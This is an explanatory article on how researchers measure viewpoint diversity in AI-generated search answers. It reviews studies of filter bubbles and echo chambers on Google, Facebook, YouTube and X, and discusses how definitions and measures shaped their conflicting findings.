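# Measuring viewpoint diversity in AI-generated answers, with lessons from the filter bubble debate

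## What is a filter bubble, and what is a generative answer?

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees online, caused by automated personalisation, in which software records what they tend to click on and shows them more of the same. A generative answer is text that a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce more of it) composes in reply to a question, with or without sources from the web. Both raise the same long-running worry that the software people use to find information leaves out viewpoints they would otherwise have met. A viewpoint here is a position on a disputed question, together with the reason for it, held by a distinct group of people or sources.

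The US entrepreneur and activist Eli Pariser popularised the term with his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) retells the book's opening anecdote. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women living in the US Northeast. One got news, including links about the spill. The other got investment information, and the closest thing to the spill on her first page was a promotional advertisement from BP. Pariser took this as a sign that each user of a search engine lives in a "personalized universe of information". Two searches show that results differed once, but not whether personalisation was the cause or how often this happens.

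Nicholas Negroponte described a personalised newspaper, the Daily Me, in 1995 and thought it was a good idea. In 2011, Pariser described the same kind of personalisation but thought it was bad. He later shifted his attention from search engines to social media, especially Facebook's news feed, and most of the public debate followed.

Many writers use "filter bubble" interchangeably with "echo chamber", a term that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied to the internet in a 2001 book. Scholars define the two in competing ways, but it helps to distinguish them by cause. In a filter bubble, an algorithm personalises what people see without their asking. For example, two neighbours might type the same question about a local tax into the same search engine, and one gets pages from the business press while the other gets pages from trade unions, because of what each clicked on last month. An echo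 chamber is any setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether because of their own choices, their contacts or an algorithm. A group chat of old friends who all vote the same way is an echo chamber, even if no algorithm ranks the messages. Selective exposure is the habit of choosing information that agrees with what one already thinks, as when a reader picks whichever of two newspapers she expects to agree with. Changing the search engine's algorithm might end the neighbours' filter bubble, but it wouldn't affect which newspaper the reader picks.

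### Seeing, clicking and changing one's mind

Researchers can measure exposure, engagement and effects on opinion, and a finding about one does not apply to the others. Exposure is what a system shows a person. Engagement is what the person then clicks, reads or shares. Effects on opinion are changes in what the person believes afterwards.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the ordinary results on many search pages, illustrate both exposure and engagement. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an overview, which is a measure of exposure. To measure engagement, the researchers looked at what people did on the results page. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with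 an overview, against 15% for pages without one, and clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1%. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview, against 16% of pages without one. These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but the data are observational and cannot establish causation.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. They also cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. Only the second experiment measured effects on opinion. Someone who reads an overview and then closes the browser has seen its content but leaves no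 click to study.

### From a ranked list to a written text

A search engine keeps an index of web pages. For each query, it scores pages mainly by relevance and source authority, with some weight for recency, variety and the user's profile, and returns a list of roughly ten links. Each link appears above a snippet in the publisher's own words. A recommender system, such as a news feed or a row of video suggestions, selects and ranks items in a similar way but needs no query, because it can use the user's past behaviour instead.

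A language model can answer from memory alone, that is, from whatever its training left in it. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents first and the model writes its answer from them. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, breaks this into steps:

1. The system settles whether to search the web at all. The wording of the question, the user's location and history, and an element of chance can all affect this.
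2. If it does search, it retrieves a set of documents.
3. It ranks those documents again and passes the top ones to the model, which has room for only so much text.
4. The model writes one answer from that text and attaches citations.

Products differ greatly in how they carry out these steps. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries to ordinary Google search and to five generative systems in September 2025. Perplexity's Sonar drew on an average of 14 web pages per query and AI Overviews on 9. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with search available as an optional tool, drew on fewer than one, so it mostly answered from memory. This worked for settled facts, and it named 249 capitals correctly without searching. But when the researchers entered a trending query about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it wrongly reported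 that he was alive.

Readers can see less about the sources when a written answer replaces a list of results. Outsiders generally cannot see all the documents the system retrieved, so a reader cannot know which ones it left out. Citations help only partly because, as Martinez points out, an engine can cite a source without using it or paraphrase one without linking to it. In the layout that Chapekis and colleagues recorded, a desktop page highlighted at most three sources until the user asked for more, and a phone might show none.

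A generative answer can also hide disagreement between its sources. Xu and colleagues describe an overview that called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director, although one of its cited sources dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024. A results page could have shown both dates, and a reader might have noticed the conflict. Little is lost when the subject is a film, but the same compression removes the dispute when sources disagree about whether a policy works.

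None of this means a generative answer must be narrower than a page of search results. People rarely look beyond the first ten links, and often not beyond the first three, whereas a model can draw on dozens of pages at once. Xu and colleagues found that the ten most common websites accounted for 29.7% of the citations in AI Overviews but 54.5% of the links on the first page of results, so the overviews' sources were less concentrated. But eight websites can easily express the same viewpoint, so a wider range of sources doesn't guarantee a wider range of viewpoints.

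### How common AI answers have become

How often an AI answer appears depends heavily on the query. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected 55,393 trending US queries and entered each into Google from a browser with no history. An AI overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. It was 84.3% for queries that began with "how" and 58.1% for queries of six or more words.

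In the spring of 2026, only 7.5% of trending queries about politics produced an overview, compared with 26.6% of those about health. Most trending political searches still led to a plain list of results. Google says it holds overviews back on sensitive subjects, but it does not publish the criteria.

The 13.7% comes from a sample of trending queries and is not a rate for Google as a whole. Just over half of those queries concerned sport, and trending searches generally lean towards short names and events. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports a much higher rate. In that audit (a systematic test of a deployed system from outside), Google returned overviews for 97.0% of 499 English queries and 97.6% of 499 Chinese ones. Any such figure should be reported together with its query sample.

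The crawl by Xu and colleagues also ended four weeks before Google changed the product. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes a search box, introduced in May 2026, that expands to fit long questions and offers AI suggestions for wording them. Google also let users ask a follow-up question from an overview and continue in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. If people also start asking longer questions in ordinary searches, and long questions still trigger overviews as they did in the spring, the overall share of searches that produce an overview has probably risen since.

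Google reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). Its separate chatbot app, Gemini, had more than 900 million in May and had reached 1 billion by late October (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*).

In surveys, 77% of US adults say they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, a December report from the Pew Research Center). Seven in ten use search engines to get news at least sometimes (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). Fewer get news from chatbots, but the share who do has risen since 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). By June, 49% of US adults used chatbots for any purpose (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot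 Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*).

The pattern looks similar outside the United States. In six countries that the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered, 24% of people used generative AI to look for information in a given week. Weekly use for news is lower, at 10% across the international sample in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), up from 7% a year earlier. It was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people called a chatbot their main source of news. Far more people therefore come across generative answers while looking for something else than go to a chatbot for news, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many of them do not realise a machine wrote what they are reading.

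### Two ways to narrow

Pariser feared that people would see different results from one another without knowing it. The degree to which different users see different things is called fragmentation. A system that writes one answer for very large numbers of people could lead to the opposite, homogenisation, in which answers from different runs, users or models become alike.

A hypothetical case shows why the two need separate tests. Suppose four people want to know about a question on which there are four serious positions. A personalised feed shows each person a different position. An answer engine gives all four the same text, which contains only one position. A better answer engine also gives them all the same text, but includes every position. An obvious test for filter bubbles is to measure how much the four people's screens overlap. The feed fails because there is no overlap. Both answer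 engines pass with complete overlap, so the test can't distinguish the engine that gives one position from the engine that gives all four.

The feed and the poorer answer engine leave each person equally badly informed, with one position out of four. But the feed's four users have seen all four positions between them and could, in principle, learn the rest by talking to one another. The engine's users have all seen the same position, so they couldn't learn the others this way.

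A common way of tuning language models is a plausible cause of homogenisation. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model towards the winners. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging these judgements serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of the raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training pushes the model towards directness for everybody. She proposes that models learn individual preferences instead. She considers the risks manageable but lists filter bubbles among them, so reducing homogenisation this way could still narrow the range of views each user sees.

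*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) takes personalisation to its extreme in a thought experiment. Software generates everything a person reads and watches, for that person only, until colleagues who mention the same documentary cannot tell whether they saw the same film. Sarkar grants that personalisation could equally show people conflicting evidence. Milder forms of personalised answers already exist. In May 2026, Google extended Personal Intelligence, which lets users connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, to nearly 200 countries and territories. An answer engine can fragment and homogenise what people read at the same time, for example by adapting tone and examples to each user while giving them all the same two arguments.

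Generative answers also vary by chance. Kirsten and colleagues asked generative systems the same yes, no or neither questions twice, five minutes apart, and the answer changed in up to 27% of cases. Two friends who repeated Pariser's experiment with a chatbot might well get different replies even without personalisation. To find out whether personalisation was the cause, they would each have to ask several times. To find out whether either of them had seen all the viewpoints on the question, they would also need a reference set, a list of those viewpoints drawn up independently of the chatbot's answers.

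## What did studies of filter bubbles find?

After Pariser's anecdote about two searches for "BP", researchers recorded the screens of many more people and compared what the software showed them with what they then chose. Most found that personalisation had only a small effect on exposure, and that changing a feed for a few weeks or months had no measurable effect on opinions. A 2026 study of X is the main exception. Definitions and methods partly explain this pattern, but the effects were also weak for substantive reasons.

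### Search results

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) studied Google Search, the kind of software that Pariser started with. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they asked volunteers about their party loyalties and had them install a browser extension that saved every page of Google results as it appeared on screen. They also logged which results people opened and which other sites they visited. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2023, covers 102,114 searches by 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 searches by 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked.

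The researchers scored each news site by who shared it in a large panel of Twitter users, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). Sites near the top of a results page counted for more. They calculated the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat at each stage. The table gives the gaps from the preprint, which had slightly larger samples.

| Partisan gap in | 2018 | 2020 |
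|---|---|---|
| News sites in people's Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For scale, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* are 0.026 apart on this measure, and Fox News and Breitbart are 0.134 apart. In 2020, Google gave strong Republicans and strong Democrats results that differed by little more than the two newspapers do, but what they read across the web differed by as much as Fox News and Breitbart do.

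In 2020, Google showed strong Republicans slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the wording of the searches. A test of personalisation should make this correction, because Google may return different pages for "death tax" and "inheritance tax" without knowing anything about the person searching. But two people who word their searches differently can still each get a one-sided page, even if the search engine treats them identically.

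Unreliable news was rare. For the average participant, 2.05% of results pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020 contained at least one unreliable news site. About 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to such sites in each year. The researchers recorded only desktop browsing and only the first page of results. They scored whole sites rather than articles, so two columns in the same newspaper that argue opposite cases get the same score.

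### News diets

People get news from many places besides Google, so data from a single platform can't establish whether someone is in an echo chamber. A person might follow only socialists on Twitter and still watch the BBC every evening. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, therefore relied mainly on surveys and web tracking that cover many sources at once.

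UK studies in the review put between 6% and 8% of the public in politically partisan online news echo chambers. One of them, a 2020 survey in seven countries, counted people who used only outlets whose audiences leaned the same way. In the UK, about 2% of people used only left-leaning outlets and about 5% only right-leaning ones. In most of the other countries the share on either side was also around 5%, but in the United States more than 10% of people relied only on partisan sources. Web tracking, which doesn't depend on people remembering what they read, gave similar figures for the UK. During the 2019 general election, 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters were in like-minded echo chambers. In all seven countries surveyed, people who regularly used no online news far outnumbered those in echo chambers.

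The reviewers also asked whether search engines and social media narrow the range of news people see. In most studies, people who reached news this way used slightly more sources, and slightly more varied ones, than they would have sought out themselves. This may be partly because people use so few sources to begin with. The median person in the UK used two news sources a week offline and one online. A search can turn up an article from a site the user would never have opened directly, and someone who is on Facebook for family photos may come across a news story. The reviewers knew of no comparable study in which algorithmic ranking led to echo chambers.

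These estimates depend on what counts as partisan. By the survey's definition, someone who reads only the BBC News website is not in an echo chamber, because the BBC's audience is politically mixed. This is true even if the BBC's coverage of a given question contains few positions. Even 6% of UK adults is more than three million people.

### Facebook's own measurements

Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) carried out the first large study of the news feed, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They could see what users' friends had shared, what the feed had then displayed and what users had clicked. The study followed 10.1 million US users over six months from July 2014. It scored some 226,000 "hard" news stories, on subjects such as politics and world affairs, by the average politics of the people who shared each one. A story was cross-cutting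 for a user if it leaned towards the other side.

*Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), a companion article by the same researchers, gives the averages. Cross-cutting stories made up 29.5% of the hard news that people's friends shared, 28.5% of what appeared in people's feeds, and 24.9% of what they clicked. If people had received stories from random users instead of friends, about 45% would have been cross-cutting for liberals and 40% for conservatives. The choice of friends therefore made much more difference than Facebook's ranking did.

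The researchers concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. This is true if choosing one's friends counts as an individual choice, but for clicks alone it is true only of conservatives. Ranking made conservatives 5% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than a like-minded one, and liberals 8% less likely. Once stories were on the screen, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting one, and liberals were 6% less likely.

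The effects of ranking and of users' own choices are also hard to separate. The click estimates adjust for a story's position in the feed, so they leave out clicks that a cross-cutting story lost because Facebook ranked it low. The ranking itself took account of which sites a person had clicked on before. The study also covered only people who state their politics on their profile, about 9% of US users, and they may behave differently from everyone else. Still, the ranking effect was small, lowering the cross-cutting share of news in the feed by about one percentage point for both liberals and conservatives.

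### The 2020 election experiments

None of this shows whether feeds change opinions. To test that, researchers have to alter some people's feeds at random and leave others' alone. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of academics do this around the 2020 US presidential election, and the first four papers appeared in 2023.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, which is roughly what a critic of filter bubbles would hope for. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. But neither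 their views on issues nor their feelings about the other party (affective polarisation) became significantly more or less polarised, and their political knowledge did not change significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common like-minded content was for all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, 14.7% from cross-cutting ones, and the rest from sources without a clear lean. Like-minded content was therefore the norm, but near-total isolation was not, since only about one user in five got more than 75% of what they saw from like-minded sources.

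In the experiment that followed, Facebook ranked everything from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random half of the 23,377 users for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Cross-cutting content rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because more of the freed space went to sources without a clear lean. None of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of them (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). They also found no effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy, that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

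The other two papers mostly fit this picture. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds did not change their attitudes either, but some conservative Facebook users were in a bubble, according to the summary in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed its algorithm during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although their control group used the altered feed.

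Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which makes Facebook's usual algorithm seem protective. Bagchi and colleagues checked this against separate Facebook data covering the months before and after, and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency changes. These temporary measures may therefore account for much of the apparent protection. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency period only partly overlapped with the experiment. Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the criticism alongside an editorial and a letter from Guess and colleagues.

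The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's everyday ranking shields people from untrustworthy news. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, but that finding now covers only the comparison between a chronological feed and a ranked feed with unusually little untrustworthy news. A comparison with the normal ranked feed might have come out differently. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is probably less vulnerable, because both of its groups stayed on the ranked feed and presumably got the same emergency changes.

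The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. But Michael Wagner, a social scientist whom the project asked to observe its work, reported that Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and had pushed to finish those papers first (quoted in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*). This may help explain why the reassuring results came out first, but it is no reason to doubt the numbers.

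### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, avoided the need for a platform's cooperation by building a working imitation of YouTube. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, on gun control and the minimum wage. Three of the experiments tested filter bubbles, in these steps:

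1. Participants answered questions about their opinions.
2. A week later, each of them started with a video on the topic, which they could watch or skip.
3. The site then offered four more videos. For some people, a "slanted" system offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other side. For others, a "balanced" system offered two from each.
4. Participants chose one and got four new suggestions, until they had watched up to five videos. A session took 15 to 30 minutes.
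5. They answered questions about their opinions again.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations get more extreme as a person keeps watching. The researchers assigned people to a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The slanted system changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed on the site. Neither it nor the increasingly extreme sequences detectably polarised people's opinions on the two policies, their feelings about the other party or their trust in the media. The choice of starting video did affect political moderates, so the survey questions could detect at least some changes in opinion.

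The experiment is most informative about the effects of a single sitting. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small, susceptible groups. They also note that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 after criticism, so studies of the current system are a poor guide to the older one. Their slanted system partly addresses this problem because they made it more one-sided than the real YouTube of the time.

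### Turning X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues had turned an algorithm off for people who were already used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of turning one on. In 2023, X let users choose between a feed that an algorithm selects and orders and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

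Among those who started on the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
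- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Turning the algorithm on shifted answers by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The interval is so wide because this estimate comes from 1,206 people, about a quarter of the sample. For people who started on the algorithmic feed, turning it off had no significant effect on the same index (0.02). Neither switch significantly changed party identification or affective polarisation.

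The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm's effect on which accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts differed by only one percentage point. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one.

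People who were new to the algorithm began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists' posts would still appear after a switch back. To check this, the researchers compared participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

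If this is right, it may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. Facebook's users had spent years with its algorithm before the researchers turned it off, and they kept the friends and pages they had gathered. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving the platform also cuts people off from those accounts, and that an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

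The explanation is plausible but not proven. X users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the sample for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment provides no direct evidence on how long the change in opinions lasts.

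X's algorithm made Republicans and independents more conservative but hardly changed Democrats' views, though the researchers caution that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Yet the algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for both groups, and by more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). Conservative posts apparently persuaded only people who were already open to them.

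This is only partly the filter bubble that Pariser described. X's algorithm did cater to users' existing tastes by favouring political activists from their own side. But it also gave everyone more conservative content, including people who would not have asked for it. A test that looked only for differences between users could easily miss a tilt that affects them all.

### Why the effects were weak

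One reason is that people do much of the narrowing themselves. In the Google study, the partisan gap widened at each step from the results page to the rest of the web. In the Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer like-minded posts became more likely to click on, like or share the ones that remained. An algorithm can offer more variety but can't make people choose it, and people who want one-sided news can find it without an algorithm. This reason applies less to generative answers, because the model has already chosen among the sources before the user reads anything. Testing whether AI search narrows differently for different users takes separate experiments.

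Any one feed is a small part of what people see and hear about politics, because they also have television, their families and the rest of the internet. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and news 6.7%. Nyhan and colleagues cut the number of like-minded posts participants saw from about 143 a day to 92. If politics made up the same share of those 51 posts as of the whole feed, participants saw three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day.

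Personalisation was also milder than Pariser feared, so experiments had little of it to remove. Facebook's ranking lowered the cross-cutting share of hard news by about one percentage point, and Google returned mostly the same news sites to everyone. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of YouTube in which automated accounts first copied the viewing histories of real users. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon became moderate too. Another study they cite found only a modest correlation between people's ideology and the slant of the videos YouTube recommended to them.

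The experiments were also short, lasting between half an hour and three months, whereas people form their political attitudes over decades. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are especially hard to shift, particularly during a presidential election. Turning on X's algorithm moved opinions about current events but not party loyalties, so studies that measured only partisanship and polarisation may have measured the attitudes least likely to change. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which researchers changed even users' feelings about the other party by moving posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed.

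Averages can also hide small groups with extreme exposure. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney discusses another paper from the Meta project, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. The paper measured how much content came from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. For the median US Facebook user, it was 1.1%. But 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content, and for the most exposed 2.5%, these sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern across the wider literature, with low average exposure and a narrow fringe of people strongly motivated to look for such material.

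The *Science Advances* study also removed these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months. None of the ten outcomes it tracked on each platform changed, even among the heaviest consumers, although the estimates for that group are less precise. But the treatment was small. It removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, and Meta's emergency measures had already cleaned up everyone's feed.

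### What weak effects do not rule out

Effects could still build up over years. Nyhan and colleagues say their experiment could not capture what Facebook had done to its users before 2020, and call for longer experiments and experiments on new users. For ethical reasons, they removed like-minded content instead of adding it, and they warn that removing it may reduce polarisation less than adding it would increase it. The X study supports this warning, because turning the algorithm on had an effect that turning it off did not reverse.

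Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on society as a whole. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials, like observational studies, rely on assumptions that social media can easily violate at that scale. A trial compares people with altered feeds to people with normal ones, on the assumption that the treatment affects only those who receive it. But a participant switched to a chronological feed still hears from friends, newspapers and politicians who have adapted to the algorithm. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, both groups are affected, so comparing them shows no difference.

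The results are also specific to the platforms and periods studied. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and exposure to falsehoods could increase considerably as a result, according to the *Science Advances* study. Gauthier and colleagues stress that what X's algorithm promotes may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

These studies mostly measured political lean rather than viewpoints. Robertson and colleagues scored websites, Bakshy and colleagues scored stories by who had shared them, and Nyhan and colleagues classified friends, pages and groups. Even the YouTube experiment, which dealt with specific policies, sorted videos into two sides. A person who watched equal numbers of videos for and against a higher minimum wage would count as having perfectly balanced viewing by these measures, even if they never came across the argument that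 tax credits would help low-paid workers more.

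## Why did studies of the same bubble disagree?

Part of the dispute over filter bubbles came from what researchers measured. In 2011, Conover and colleagues studied political messages on Twitter. Their map of who retweeted whom showed two political groups with hardly any contact, but their map of who talked to whom showed people regularly encountering messages from the other side. A team that had collected only the retweets would have reported an echo chamber. Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, describes this study and suggests that people have more to talk about when they disagree.

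The wider literature splits in a similar way. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 129 echo chamber studies, in which results varied with the definitions and measures researchers chose. Studies that looked for homophily (people's tendency to connect with others like themselves) or applied computational methods to platform data often supported the idea of echo chambers, while studies that measured what content people saw or surveyed all the media they used tended not to. The Reuters Institute review, which drew mainly on studies of all the media people use, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

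Both kinds of study can be right because they measure different things. A map of ties shows whom people chose to connect with, but it counts a like-minded friend who posts only about gardening as much as a campaigner. A survey of media diets covers television and newspapers, but it relies on people's memory and usually records which outlets they used rather than which arguments they came across.

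Results also depend on the country studied. Dahlgren cites a comparison of Twitter in 16 countries that found more polarisation in two-party systems than in multi-party ones, so the same method might show a large divide among US users and a smaller one in a multi-party country.

Simulations tend to produce the largest bubbles. According to Dahlgren, some mathematical models generate extremely large ones, while studies of real people find almost none. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) warn in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that studies using bots that click in a fixed or purely random way can greatly overstate how much extreme content a platform recommends to people. The same is probably true of studies using simulated users.

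Even researchers who quantify the filter bubble use different units. The measures Stray and colleagues list include the squared difference between a person's opinion and those of their contacts, the percentage of a person's news visits that went to sites from the other political side, and the average political slant of the videos YouTube recommends. Nobody can average these into a single estimate of how strong filter bubbles are.

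### Three things under one name

Albert and colleagues examined what researchers had measured when they said they were measuring a filter bubble, and found three different phenomena across the 40 papers they coded. They searched four databases for papers published between 2011 and 2024, which produced 961 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they had 116 eligible papers. They coded these in rounds of ten and stopped after four rounds, when further papers no longer added anything substantially new.

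The first is narrow exposure, which researchers look for in the recommender system's output, before the user responds to it. Michiels and colleagues (2023), for example, measured how much the recommendations on two news websites varied in topic and politics. They compared lists of generally popular articles with lists from collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar behaviour have liked.

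Other researchers look at whether people's behaviour narrows. Anwar and colleagues (2024) simulated users who consumed some of the items a recommender offered them, and these choices influenced later recommendations. They measured how varied each user's consumption was and how much users differed from one another. The two measures can change independently, since everyone might consume a wider range of items while becoming more like everyone else.

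In the third group of studies, the bubble is a change in what people want or believe. Gausen and colleagues (2022) simulated a social network in which users' preferences could shift, and ran it using four algorithms with different objectives. They also measured exposure, so a single study can cover more than one of the three phenomena.

A person can be in one of these bubbles without being in the others. Someone who ignores a platform's narrow recommendations and goes directly to five newspapers' websites has narrow exposure on that platform but varied behaviour. Someone who always picks the same columnist from varied recommendations has varied exposure but narrow behaviour. Similarly, whether Robertson and colleagues found a filter bubble on Google depends on whether one counts the results people were shown or the results they clicked.

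The 40 papers can't show how common each approach is, because Albert and colleagues chose them for variety, not as a representative sample. They also excluded papers that mainly studied the consequences of presumed filter bubbles. An experiment that tests only whether a changed feed alters attitudes therefore addresses a different question from the 40 papers.

Across all three groups, researchers mostly varied the algorithm and gave much less attention to the interface, the stock of available items or the editors who promote some of them. This could be another source of disagreement. In one of the exceptions, Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2019) compared people's browsing when new tabs showed recommendations and when they were blank. Their paper's title reports that the recommendations "strongly concentrate web browsing to familiar sources". A study that compared two ranking algorithms on the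 same new-tab page would have missed the effect of showing recommendations at all.

### A definition that researchers can test

*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers could not settle whether filter bubbles exist, or what causes them, without a definition they could check against data. It defined a technological filter bubble as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time" (quoted in Stray and colleagues). The decrease can be in any dimension of diversity, but it must result from the choices of the recommender's stakeholders, the parties with a say or an interest in what it recommends.

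This definition is much easier to test than a "unique universe of information". A researcher can measure the diversity of a user's recommendations in January and again in December and check whether it fell. The definition also fits Pariser's account of a process that builds up click by click.

Defining a filter bubble as a decline in viewpoint diversity over time works badly for a system that was narrow from the start. Suppose one news app recommends articles with eight viewpoints on housing policy in January and six in December, while another recommends articles with the same two all year. Only the first app creates a filter bubble by this definition, although its readers still see three times as many viewpoints in December as the other app's readers. A chatbot that had given everyone the same two arguments since its release would not count as creating a filter bubble either.

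It seems reasonable for the definition to treat constant narrowness as a different fault with different causes, such as a small catalogue or a one-sided editorial policy. But a finding of "no filter bubble" then doesn't show whether people see enough viewpoints. To find that out, researchers need to report the level of diversity as well as the trend.

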